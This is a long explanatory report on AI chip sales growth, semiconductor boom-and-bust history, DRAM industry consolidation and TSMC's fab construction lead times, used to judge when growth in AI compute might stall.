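# When AI compute growth will stall: the evidence from semiconductor capacity cycles

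## How fast is AI compute growing, and what would count as a stall?

AI compute is the computing power of the chips made to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers through weeks of arithmetic. Running the model, called inference, takes more arithmetic for every answer. Both need thousands of specialised chips working together in a data center. Sales of these chips, measured in computing power, have more than doubled every year since 2023.

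Growth at that pace has to end eventually. Chip factories take years to build, memory makers have gone through decades of booms and crashes, and a few very large companies pay for most of the expansion. But people use "the end of the growth" for different events, some much milder than others, and published growth figures range from 2.5-fold to more than threefold a year, depending on where the count starts.

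### What goes into an AI chip, and who buys it

What buyers call an AI chip is a package of several chips. The processor die in the middle does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. HBM is a fast, expensive form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

*How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) describes how a processor is designed and manufactured. A designer spends a year or more on the layout. A factory, or fab, then prints the layout onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etches away the exposed lines, then repeats the process for each layer, which takes hundreds of steps in all. A second facility saws the wafer into dies and tests them. In the last step, packaging, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses a process called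 CoWoS for Nvidia's H100 chip. CoWoS places the processor and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries signals between them.

Few companies can do any step of making AI chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, names Nvidia as the leading designer, followed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. TSMC makes the processors for all of them except Huawei, which built a separate supply chain after US export controls cut it off. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM and ship it to TSMC for packaging. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

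A processor without memory is of no use to a data center, and neither is memory without a processor. Output therefore grows only as fast as the slowest of the three steps: processor dies, HBM or packaging. (Epoch AI thought HBM was perhaps the tightest of them in late 2025.)

The buyers are as concentrated as the makers. According to Epoch AI, the five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, mostly rent their chips from companies like these.

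### Flow, stock and three kinds of ending

New capacity is the AI compute sold in a given quarter or year. The installed stock is all the AI compute that exists at a given moment, or everything sold so far minus the chips that owners have retired. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, the peak calculating speed of one Nvidia H100.

Suppose buyers bought 4 million H100-equivalents two years ago and 10 million last year, which is 2.5-fold growth. If they buy 18 million this year, growth has slowed to 1.8-fold, which is a slowdown. Buying 10 million again would be a stall, and buying 7 million would be a contraction. These comparisons are annual because quarterly purchases fluctuate whenever a new generation of chips arrives.

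Some of the AI chips sold are not yet running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running at that date; if it takes two, only about 12 million were. The delay also varies. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and of only weeks by the end of that year. A change in installation speed can therefore make usable compute grow faster or slower than sales for a while, even if fab output does not change.

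### How fast new capacity is growing

In the most recent estimate, dated October 29, 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Growth has slowed once already. Juniewicz and You saw some signs that it is slowing again, but the signs were not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary quarterly noise could have produced them. They also suggested that the data may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations, because Nvidia had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet booked any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

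The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a real change. Only about ten quarters have passed since the start of 2024, and a test on ten noisy points could easily miss one. The one later data point leans the other way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimated in November 2026 that the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as all the big designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024. But the estimate covers only one designer in one quarter, in the middle of a switch to a more powerful chip.

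In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher figure, 3.3-fold a year. The gap comes mostly from the starting date. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onward, which gives a single growth rate for the whole period. That rate falls between the sixfold growth of one year and the 2.5-fold growth of others. The 90% confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1, assumes that growth was steady throughout. If growth changed pace after 2023, the current rate could be 2.5-fold even though that is below the interval.

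The quarterly entries behind the January estimate show a second, smaller reason. Added up for the third quarter of each year, in H100-equivalents, they give the following:

| Third quarter | All designers counted | Growth | Nvidia only | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5× | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9× | 2,373,000 | 2.9× |

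The column for all designers falls smoothly from 5.3 to 2.9, but it covers more companies over time. Google is included only from late 2022, and AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Epoch AI calls the effect on the growth rate minimal, since the companies added later made up less than a tenth of everything sold up to early 2024. But they supplied about a quarter of the new capacity in the table in the first quarter of 2024, so part of that year's growth comes from counting more companies. The October estimate avoids this problem because it starts in 2024. For Nvidia, which the data cover throughout, growth dropped sharply in 2024 and then picked up as its Blackwell generation took over from the H100. This dip and recovery is a good reason not to read a trend into two or three quarters of weak growth.

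Epoch AI earlier found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so 2.5-fold growth looks close to normal and 2023 looks like the exception.

### How solid the estimates are

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's unit sales from its revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion from AI computing hardware and related services in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The paper splits such revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers told investors, then divides each part by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 for an H100 or the closely related H200. Finally, it multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's peak speed relative to the H100.

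Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check the model. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is fairly close for this kind of estimate. But it undercounted the newest and most powerful chips, which makes recent growth look slightly lower than it was. An error of the same percentage every year would not have affected the growth rate.

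For the other designers the ground is softer:

- For Google, the researchers start from Broadcom's revenue, estimate the part that comes from TPUs, and divide by a price that they build up from the cost of components and a guess at Broadcom's margin.
- For Huawei, they weigh outside analysts against each other. Estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.
- For Amazon, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, began with two data center sites that held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, judged that these were around half of the total, and arrived at 2.5 million. The researchers have since obtained a direct figure from Amazon, but it remains the company they are least sure about.

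The timing in the January data can be rough. The data list 125,000 Trainium2 chips for each quarter of 2024, although the chip became available only late that year, because the figure is an annual guess divided by four. This has little effect on a growth rate measured over several years, but it makes the figures for single quarters unreliable.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. It counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and does not subtract retired ones. It leaves out smaller chip designers.

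Measured growth also depends on the unit. An H100-equivalent compares chips by how many 8-bit calculations they can theoretically perform per second, but real work also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that includes both. In November 2026 he reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models through long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power by the usual measure had grown 2.6-fold. The choice of unit makes a bigger difference than all the uncertainty about sales figures. New capacity could stall in H100-equivalents while the useful work the new chips can do keeps rising.

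### Spending times price-performance

Whatever the unit, a simple identity splits the growth in two:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that price-performance, the computing power that one dollar buys, has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. This counts only spending on the chips themselves and adjusts for inflation. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must be growing by 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or about 1.7-fold. The periods behind these two growth rates do not match exactly, but the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, an independent figure that also covers buildings and other equipment, has been growing at a similar rate of about 70% a year.

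Price-performance, the second factor, improves in spurts. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. In the January data, an H100 cost about $25,000. A Blackwell B200 cost about $37,000 but did the work of 2.5 H100s, which comes to about $14,600 per H100-equivalent. A buyer who switched therefore got 1.7 times the compute for the same money. The long-run gains have been slower, with price-performance doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or growing 1.3-fold a year. If its growth fell back to that rate and spending kept growing at its current pace, new capacity would grow 2.2-fold a year, which would already count as a slowdown.

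Under this identity, new capacity still grows by about half in a year if buyers hold spending flat and price-performance improves 1.49-fold. That is a steep slowdown but not a stall. Spending would have to fall by a third for new capacity to stop growing while chips improve at that rate. In a period like early 2024, however, when a dollar bought hardly more compute than the year before, flat spending would have been enough to cause a stall.

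The identity is true by definition, but forecasts that use it need caution because its two factors, spending and price-performance, are not independent. When fabs and memory makers are running at full capacity, extra spending raises the price of chips without increasing the number produced. Price-performance falls as spending rises, and factory output still limits new compute capacity. Growth could therefore stall even in a year of record spending.

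### What a stall would do to the stock

Most users of AI compute care about the total stock of chips, since a model runs as well on last year's chips as on this month's. We can calculate how that stock changes after a stall with arithmetic.

If new capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year for many years and no chips retire, the latest year's additions make up 60% of total capacity. Counting those additions as 1, the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. If additions then stay flat, total capacity still grows by 60% the next year.

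| Year | New capacity | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5× |
| First flat year | 1 | 2.67 | 1.6× |
| Second flat year | 1 | 3.67 | 1.38× |
| Third flat year | 1 | 4.67 | 1.27× |

If chip sales stayed flat for three years, the world would end up with 2.8 times the compute it started with. If new capacity fell by half in the first year, total compute would still grow 1.3-fold that year.

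The real stock of AI compute is younger than in this model. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year, an after-effect of the 2023 surge. Adding the same amount of compute again the next year would have raised the stock 1.67-fold.

Retirement changes little at first because the oldest chips are such a small part of the total. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the available compute in the example keeps growing for four years after chip sales stall, then levels off at about three times its starting size. From then on, each year's purchases only replace the chips that wear out.

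## Why has the chip industry moved in booms and busts?

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counted 14 chip industry downturns since the market for integrated circuits began in 1963, or one every 4.4 years. In these downturns, chip sales fell by an average of 8% and sales of chipmaking equipment by 20%. Memory makers have fared much worse than average, with DRAM revenue falling by more than a third in both 2019 and 2023.

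The usual explanation is that fabs take so long to build that their output arrives after the demand that prompted them has faded. This explains a lot about prices and profits but less about how many chips the industry makes in a bad year, and AI compute depends on the number of chips.

### From shortage to glut

A boom usually begins with a new use for chips. In the early 1990s it was the personal computer, which kept demand for memory extraordinarily high for about three years, and from around 1995 it was the internet. The economist Kenneth Flamm gave both examples in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), where he also listed the industry features that turn such booms into busts.

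Chip makers' best fabs already run at full capacity, so when demand jumps, they cannot raise output right away and prices rise. High prices make a new fab look profitable to every maker at the same time. When Flamm spoke, a fab took one to two years to build. Companies that order fabs during the same boom therefore start production at around the same time, often when demand is already fading.

Chipmakers can't stockpile the surplus, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. They also can't recover their investment by selling a fab, because used fabs fetch little. So they sell chips at whatever price they can get, prices collapse, and they postpone their next fabs. Demand keeps growing, partly because chips are now cheap, and after a few years of little building the next shortage begins. The trade site SemiWiki describes a cycle of about four years, in which supply and demand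 match only briefly, every second year or so.

### The cobweb model

Economists have a simple model of booms and busts called the cobweb model, which Nicholas Kaldor named in 1934 with farm goods in mind. A farmer decides how much to plant based on this year's price but sells the crop at next year's price. For chips, one period of the model is the lead time from deciding to add capacity to getting useful output.

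Let P be the price, Q the quantity and t the period:

what buyers take: Qₜ = a − b × Pₜ

what producers deliver: Qₜ = c + d × Pₜ₋₁

Here b is the number of units that buyers give up for each extra dollar of price, and d is the number of units that producers add, one period later, for each extra dollar. Producers sell everything they make, so the two quantities are equal, and the price follows:

Pₜ = (a − c) ÷ b − (d ÷ b) × Pₜ₋₁

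Only one price repeats itself forever, P* = (a − c) ÷ (b + d). From any other starting point, the gap between the price and P* changes like this:

Pₜ − P* = −(d ÷ b) × (Pₜ₋₁ − P*)

Because of the minus sign, a price that is too high in one period is too low in the next, and vice versa. The ratio d ÷ b sets the size of each swing relative to the last. The swings die out if d is smaller than b, which means producers respond to price less strongly than buyers do. They grow if d is larger than b, and stay the same size if the two are equal.

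Suppose buyers take 150 − 5P units and producers deliver 60 + 4P, where P is the price in dollars. The steady price is $10, with 100 units sold. Then a shortage pushes the price to $15. The last column of the table shows the price if producers respond more strongly and deliver 40 + 6P.

| Period | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Price with a stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.00 | 75 | $1,125 | $15.00 |
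| 1 | $6.00 | 120 | $720 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $13.20 | 84 | $1,109 | $17.20 |
| 3 | $7.44 | 113 | $839 | $1.36 |

Between periods 0 and 1, revenue falls by 36% although producers sell 60% more units. This happens because buyers in the example respond weakly to price. Memory buyers do too, at least in the short run. A PC maker does not double the memory in its computers as soon as the price halves.

Real producers are less short-sighted than the ones in the model. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler objected in 1935 that pig farmers consider several years of prices before deciding how many pigs to raise. A fab also lasts for many years, so a chip maker that built too much can't cut back the next spring as a crop farmer can, and has to wait for demand to catch up.

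The model also leaves out what starts the swings. Hutcheson found that heavy spending on capacity is a poor predictor of how bad the next bust will be. He argues that changes in demand triggered the swings and that the long delay between spending and output made them worse. If he is right, a record year for fab investment is weak evidence that a bust is close.

### The boom of 2006

*The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) follows one DRAM cycle from start to finish. DRAM ran short in 2006 for ordinary reasons. PC makers sold more computers than they had planned, partly because China had become the second-largest PC market. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, had also switched some of its DRAM lines to flash memory, which keeps data without power, and had a deal to supply Apple with flash for the iPod Nano. DRAM prices rose, and by the last quarter of 2006 the Taiwanese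 maker Powerchip had an operating margin of 43%.

DRAM makers then had several reasons to build. Microsoft was about to launch Windows Vista, and industry experts expected it to at least double the memory in an average PC. Chips cost less to make on new 12-inch wafers than on the old 8-inch ones, and after a good year the makers could finally afford fabs that used the larger wafers. Credit was also easy to get, and Taiwan's financial sector put about $25 billion into the island's DRAM makers. Elpida of Japan planned four fabs with Powerchip and announced that it would overtake Samsung.

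Vista did not bring the demand. By April 2007 the price that large buyers paid had dropped close to the makers' cash costs, and under the simple model the makers should have started to cut back. Most of them stuck to their investment plans, which the press called a chicken game. They had learned from earlier busts that the producer with the lowest costs survives. They could lower costs by using larger wafers and finer circuits, but both also raise output. Moving from 70-nanometer to 60-nanometer circuits, for instance, gave about 30% more DRAM. Samsung raised its DRAM output by 31% in a year.

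Powerchip, Elpida and Hynix did not announce production cuts until September 2008, just as the financial crisis froze demand. The price of a standard DRAM chip fell from a 2008 high of $2.29 to $0.58, and one common type sold for less than the cost of its materials. Construction delays only partly explain this bust, because the makers could see the glut for more than a year and each had its own reasons to add to it.

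### Six downturns

World chip sales fell by 17% in 1985, according to SemiWiki's *The Semiconductor Market Downturn Has Started*. In 1996 they fell by about 9%, almost entirely because of DRAM, whose price dropped by roughly 80%. The rush around Windows 95 had overshot, and new capacity in Korea, Japan and Taiwan arrived at the same time. The 1996 figures come from *Prior cycles*, an unsigned history, so they are less reliable than those for later busts.

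| Downturn | World chip revenue | DRAM | Silicon wafer area | Fall and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | Micron's quarterly sales −73% | −29% | Three quarters of steep decline, then level in the last quarter of 2001 |
| 2008–2009 | −21% from one half-year to the next | Chip price −75% | −18% | Wafer area above its 2008 level in 2010 |
| 2019 | −12% | Revenue −37.5%, average price −47% | −7% | Decline from late 2018; revenue in 2020 still 5% below 2018 |
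| 2023 | −8% to −11% | Revenue −38.5% | −14% | Decline from mid-2022; growth again in the second half of 2023 |

Wafer area is the amount of blank silicon that chip makers buy, a rough measure of physical output. The figures since 2008 come from the suppliers' association SEMI, and the 2001 figure comes from Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002).

The deepest downturn came in 2001, when the internet and telecom boom ended. The Register (2001) reported that WSTS, the industry's statistics body, expected sales to drop from $204 billion to about $139 billion, after earlier forecasting $177 billion. The research company Dataquest had been further off, forecasting in October 2000 that sales would grow 27.5% in 2001 (Design & Reuse, 2001). The memory maker Micron reported sales of $424 million in the quarter to November 2001, down from $1,572 million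 a year earlier, and the chips it sold that quarter had cost $637 million to make (Micron, *10-Q*, 2002). World sales stopped falling in the fourth quarter, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002).

The financial crisis brought a faster fall. Chip sales dropped 21% between the second half of 2008 and the first half of 2009, according to SemiWiki's *The Coming China Chipocalypse*. Physical output, measured by wafer area, was 57% lower in the first quarter of 2009 than a year earlier, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments decline* (2009). The recovery was also fast, and chip makers bought more silicon in 2010 than in 2008.

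The bust of 2019 is the closest precedent for AI compute. Gartner (2020), a market research company, traced the DRAM glut to a sudden fall in demand from the hyperscalers, the same kind of company that now buys most AI chips. Once they stopped buying, it became clear that computer makers had too much memory in stock, and the excess took half a year to work off. *Executive Analysis*, from the electronic components trade association ECIA, noted that the economy was strong at the time, even though chip sales had their second-worst fourth quarter, after that of 2008. The recovery took longer than after the financial crisis, and Gartner (2021) reported that revenue was still lower in 2020 than in 2018.

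Hutcheson writes that the world economy lost momentum before every one of the downturns, meaning that its growth rate fell. But the growth rate also falls in many years when chip sales do well, so using it to predict chip downturns would give many false alarms.

World chip revenue fell 11% in 2023, according to Gartner (2024), which attributed the fall to weakness in phones, PCs and servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, put the fall at 8% (Pollard, 2024, *SIA Analysis*). The association expected growth of 13% in 2024, enough to pass the 2022 record.

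Investment in fabs used to swing more than chip sales. Sales of chip-making equipment fell by 41% in 2001, and new orders at the end of that year were 67% lower than a year before, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. Capital spending also used to jump by 45% or more two years after a cutback, according to the research company IC Insights, cited in Fudzilla's *Semiconductor industry's capital spending enters two years of doom*. That pattern broke in 2015, when spending fell slightly. Spending rose by only 4% in 2016, then by 41% in 2017.

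Sales of chipmaking equipment fell by just 1.3% in 2023 (SEMI, 2024). But that total covers all kinds of chips, and memory makers were cutting investment. Micron announced that it would cut capital spending further than it had already planned, in a statement TechPowerUp reprinted.

### Why memory swings more than processors

In 2019, revenue fell by 38% at SK Hynix, which makes memory, and by 0.7% at Intel, which mostly makes processors. In the 2023 bust, memory revenue fell by 37% and revenue from all other chips by only 3%, while Nvidia's revenue grew by 56%.

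The chip industry has moved in booms and busts partly because memory chips are interchangeable. DRAM follows common standards, so a buyer can replace one maker's chips with another's and will usually take the cheapest. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* names this as a source of the cycle, and slowing gains in memory density as a newer one. Makers used to lower the cost of memory steadily by packing more of it onto each chip. As those gains slow, prices depend more on how much factory capacity the industry adds.

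Contracts gave chipmakers little protection. Micron's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report, states that customers could cancel orders without significant penalty, and that many found it hard to sign long contracts at fixed prices in a volatile market. Micron therefore didn't consider its order book a reliable guide to future sales.

The cost of a fab also helps explain how a modest surplus can bring prices down so far. Suppose a memory chip costs $3 to make, of which $2 pays for the fab and $1 for materials, power and testing. If the price drops to $1.50, the maker loses $1.50 on every chip. But if it stops production, it still has to pay for the fab, and loses $2 for every chip it doesn't make. It will therefore keep the line running until the price falls below $1, and so will its competitors.

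Unlike memory, a processor manufactured by TSMC is made to one customer's order, and that customer cannot easily take the design to another factory. No other buyer can use the chip, so there is little reason to make extra and sell them cheaply. When demand falls, the factory mostly makes fewer processors, while memory makers mostly keep producing and accept a lower price, at least for a while. This fits Gartner's comment that in 2023 most makers of other chips had a "relatively benign pricing environment" while memory prices collapsed.

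An AI chip contains both memory and a processor. A glut of memory would make the chip cheaper to build, but a fall in orders for the processor would directly reduce the number of chips built.

### Ten memory makers, then three

Flamm found that from the 1970s into the 1990s, DRAM was about as concentrated as an industry of ten companies of equal size. The leader changed with almost every generation of chip, from NEC to Toshiba to Hitachi. Newcomers could still afford to enter. According to Lee, a fab of efficient size cost $4 million in 1971 but $3 billion by 2004.

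The busts then drove DRAM makers out of the business one after another. Intel had already left in the 1980s, when it couldn't match the costs of its Japanese rivals. Texas Instruments sold its DRAM business to Micron in 1998. Toshiba stopped making ordinary DRAM after the crash of 2001, and Micron bought its Virginia operations for $328 million. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in January 2009. Elpida survived on public money and bank loans until February 2012, when it filed for bankruptcy protection with $5.6 billion in debt. Micron later bought it.

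Debt and scale determined which DRAM makers dropped out first. In March 2009 Samsung was still using 89% of its 12-inch capacity and Micron 100%, while the Taiwanese makers Powerchip and ProMOS were using 23% and 15%. By 2013 three large DRAM producers remained: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Lee, writing in 2015 after two calm years, predicted that "the cycle will vanish eventually as the industry becomes more concentrated". He argued that three companies can watch each other and hold back, and that new rivals can't afford to enter. His prediction depended on barriers to entry continuing to rise and no new technology from outside upsetting the industry.

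The next two busts contradicted his prediction. DRAM revenue fell by 37.5% in 2019 and by 38.5% in 2023, and Gartner called the 2023 memory slump one of the worst in history. His conditions don't explain the failure, because Gartner blamed neither bust on newcomers or a rival technology. Both times, customers who already held large inventories suddenly bought less. Three makers can tacitly agree not to build too much, but they can't know what their customers will order next year.

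An older case hints that coordination has limits. According to *Prior cycles*, US prosecutors dated a price-fixing conspiracy among DRAM makers from April 1999 to June 2002. The worst crash in the industry's history came midway through that period.

The makers did change how they behaved once prices had fallen. In 2007 they had raised output in a falling market. In the downturn of 2022 and 2023, Micron cut the number of wafers it started, first by about 20% and then by close to 30%, as it reported in *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023). It expected to produce fewer bits of DRAM in 2023 than in 2022. All three makers survived the downturn. Micron's revenue halved and it lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, but its *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) shows that it still had $10.5 billion in cash and investments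 at the end of that year.

Industry concentration seems to have ended the bankruptcies but not the price crashes. It may also have made output less steady, since three makers with cash in the bank can shut down lines that ten indebted ones would have kept running. One maker's cuts in one bust are weak evidence for that, but if it is true, a glut may not keep chips plentiful.

### What carries over to AI compute

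A chip bust can lower prices without reducing output. In 2019, DRAM revenue fell to 62.5% of the previous year's and the average price fell to 52.6%, so the volume sold must have grown by about 19%. In the cobweb example, too, the bust is the period with the most units. These examples suggest that a bust might hardly affect AI compute, but they don't establish it.

The history of wafer area doesn't support the idea that physical output simply carries on through a bust, even though wafer area is an imperfect measure of output. In 2001 the area fell almost as much as revenue, and in 2023 it fell more. These figures probably overstate the drop in chip production, because chip makers also use up their stock of blank wafers in a slump. Each wafer also carries more memory or computing power as the technology improves. If area falls by 14% while output per wafer rises by 30%, as it did in Lee's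 example from 2007, total output still grows by about 12%.

The newest fabs have held up best. Flamm reported that in the slump of 2001, plants using what had recently been the most advanced wafer size ran at 70% to 80% of capacity, while the newest lines ran as full as they could. AI processors also come from advanced lines, but the newest lines stayed full in 2001 because they made the best chips most cheaply for many different customers. If AI buyers cut their orders, TSMC would need other customers to fill the same lines. It might find them among buyers of phone and PC chips, but those chips would not add to AI compute.

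At the recent pace of price-performance gains, spending on AI chips would have to fall by about a third to cause a stall. If spending fell by 8%, as in Hutcheson's average downturn, new capacity would still grow by 37%. A 32% fall, as in 2001, would be almost exactly enough to cause a stall, and a fall like DRAM's in 2019 or 2023 would shrink new capacity by 7% or 8%.

The worse cases are probably a better guide to AI chips than world chip sales are. World sales include chips for cars, phones, washing machines and other products, and a weak year for one can be a good year for another. AI chips are one product with a handful of large buyers, so they are more like DRAM in 2019 than the industry as a whole. But if oversupply caused a bust, AI chips would also get cheaper, and each dollar would buy more compute than the calculation allows for.

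A bust can also limit AI compute years after it ends, because of the fabs that chipmakers didn't build. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, described the DRAM shortage of late 2025 as in some ways a classic reversal of the 2023 glut. AI chips use HBM, a kind of DRAM, so such a shortage can limit their supply too.

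## How long does it take to add chip capacity?

A new leading-edge fab takes three to five years from the decision to build until it produces chips in useful volume, longer than it used to. When Kenneth Flamm described the industry's cycles two decades ago, a fab took one to two years to build. TSMC now needs two to three years to build one, then another one to two to increase its output. Existing fabs can increase output sooner, but by much less.

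### From demand to finished chips

Before TSMC spends money on a fab, its managers have to judge whether the demand will still be there when it opens. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. TSMC announced its 2026 budget on the same call.

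The next step is to secure a site and permits. In the United States, federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI (2025), who expected these reviews to matter less in the current political climate. A company can also buy land in advance, as TSMC did when it bought a second large piece of land in Arizona, partly to keep its options open.

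Building a US fab took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020. The machines cannot be installed until the fab has a cleanroom, a nearly dust-free hall, to hold them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) names limited cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not simply start more 3-nanometer wafers.

ASML's tools take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so ordering them while the building is still going up saves time. Once the tools are in, engineers adjust the process until most of the chips on each wafer work. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said this ramp takes one to two years.

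Each wafer then goes through hundreds of steps before the finished dies are packaged. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, reports that the company's inventory, which includes unfinished wafers, equaled 82 days of cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026. This is only a rough guide to production time, but it suggests that production takes months, a small part of the total time needed to add capacity.

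Other kinds of expansion skip some of these stages. Packaging tools have lead times of at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). But an entirely new process adds years of development. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, the successor to the 2-nanometer generation, build capacity for it and ramp it up.

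| Kind of expansion | What takes the time | Decision to useful output |
|---|---|---|
| More wafers from existing lines | Converting tools, raising productivity | Within a year or two |
| Packaging line in an existing building | Tools, at least 7–9 months, then installation | Roughly a year |
| Upgrade of an existing fab | ASML tools, 12–18 months, then installation and ramp | About 2 years |
| New fab for an existing process | Construction, 2–3 years, then ramp, 1–2 years | 3–5 years |
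| New fab for a new process | Development as well as construction | 5–7 years |

The one-year figure for packaging is an estimate based on tool lead times, but reported capacity growth supports it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in early 2025 that advanced packaging capacity had quadrupled in less than two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. That is barely enough time to open a new fab.

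### Four fabs in Arizona

In January 2026 TSMC had four Arizona fabs, each at a different stage. The first had been in volume production since the last quarter of 2024. The second building was finished but had no tools. Construction had started on the third, and the company was applying for permits for the fourth.

By October TSMC was installing tools in the second fab and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reported. Volume production will therefore start at least about a year and a half after the building was finished, and full output will come later. TSMC was hurrying and had already brought the date forward once, to the second half of 2027, but nine more months of effort brought it forward by a few months at most.

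Announcement dates can make adding capacity look faster than it is. In April 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, at most 15 months later. In October it announced another there for the first half of 2028. Both schedules are shorter than the two to three years that Wei gives for construction alone. TSMC had probably begun to prepare the sites or the buildings before it told investors what they were for.

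Some announced expansions have no date. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for perhaps four or more further fabs, which brought the planned total there to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market. The spending is therefore optional, and a forecast can't treat it as certain to produce chips. TSMC can also leave a finished building empty and order its tools later, so it can probably slow an expansion much faster than it can start one.

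### Why TSMC waited

TSMC's capital expenditure (capex) shows when the company started to act on the AI boom. The first two rows of the table were calculated by subtraction, because TSMC gave only multi-year totals for that period on its January call.

| Period | TSMC's capex |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 together | about $66 billion |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
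| 2026, guidance in January | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, guidance since July | $60–64 billion |

Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capex didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. For two years the company spent less than its average for 2021 and 2022. They think TSMC was unprepared for the surge in AI demand.

It is a little harsh to say that TSMC invested too slowly for AI. In 2021, during the pandemic chip boom, it planned to spend about $100 billion over three years. It spent about $96 billion, and world chip sales fell in the third year. AI was also easy to overlook in a fab's orders. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that AI chips brought in about a fifth of all chip revenue in 2024 but took up less than 0.2% of the wafers. Total capital spending also doesn't show the shift toward packaging, an early bottleneck of the AI boom. Packaging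 used to get less than a tenth of TSMC's budget. Now packaging, testing, mask making and other items together get 10% to 20%.

In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending on this scale would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. The cloud companies persuaded him by showing him evidence that AI was helping their business, and he also checked their finances.

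By July he was worried that customers' orders, added together, overstated demand. He said he believed what each customer told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three rivals each plan to win half of a market, a supplier who trusts all three will build for 150% of it. TSMC therefore applies its own judgment to customers' forecasts. It also checks the progress of data center buildings and racks to make sure its chips do not end up in a warehouse. By October it was sending its own teams to look at construction and power supply in the United States.

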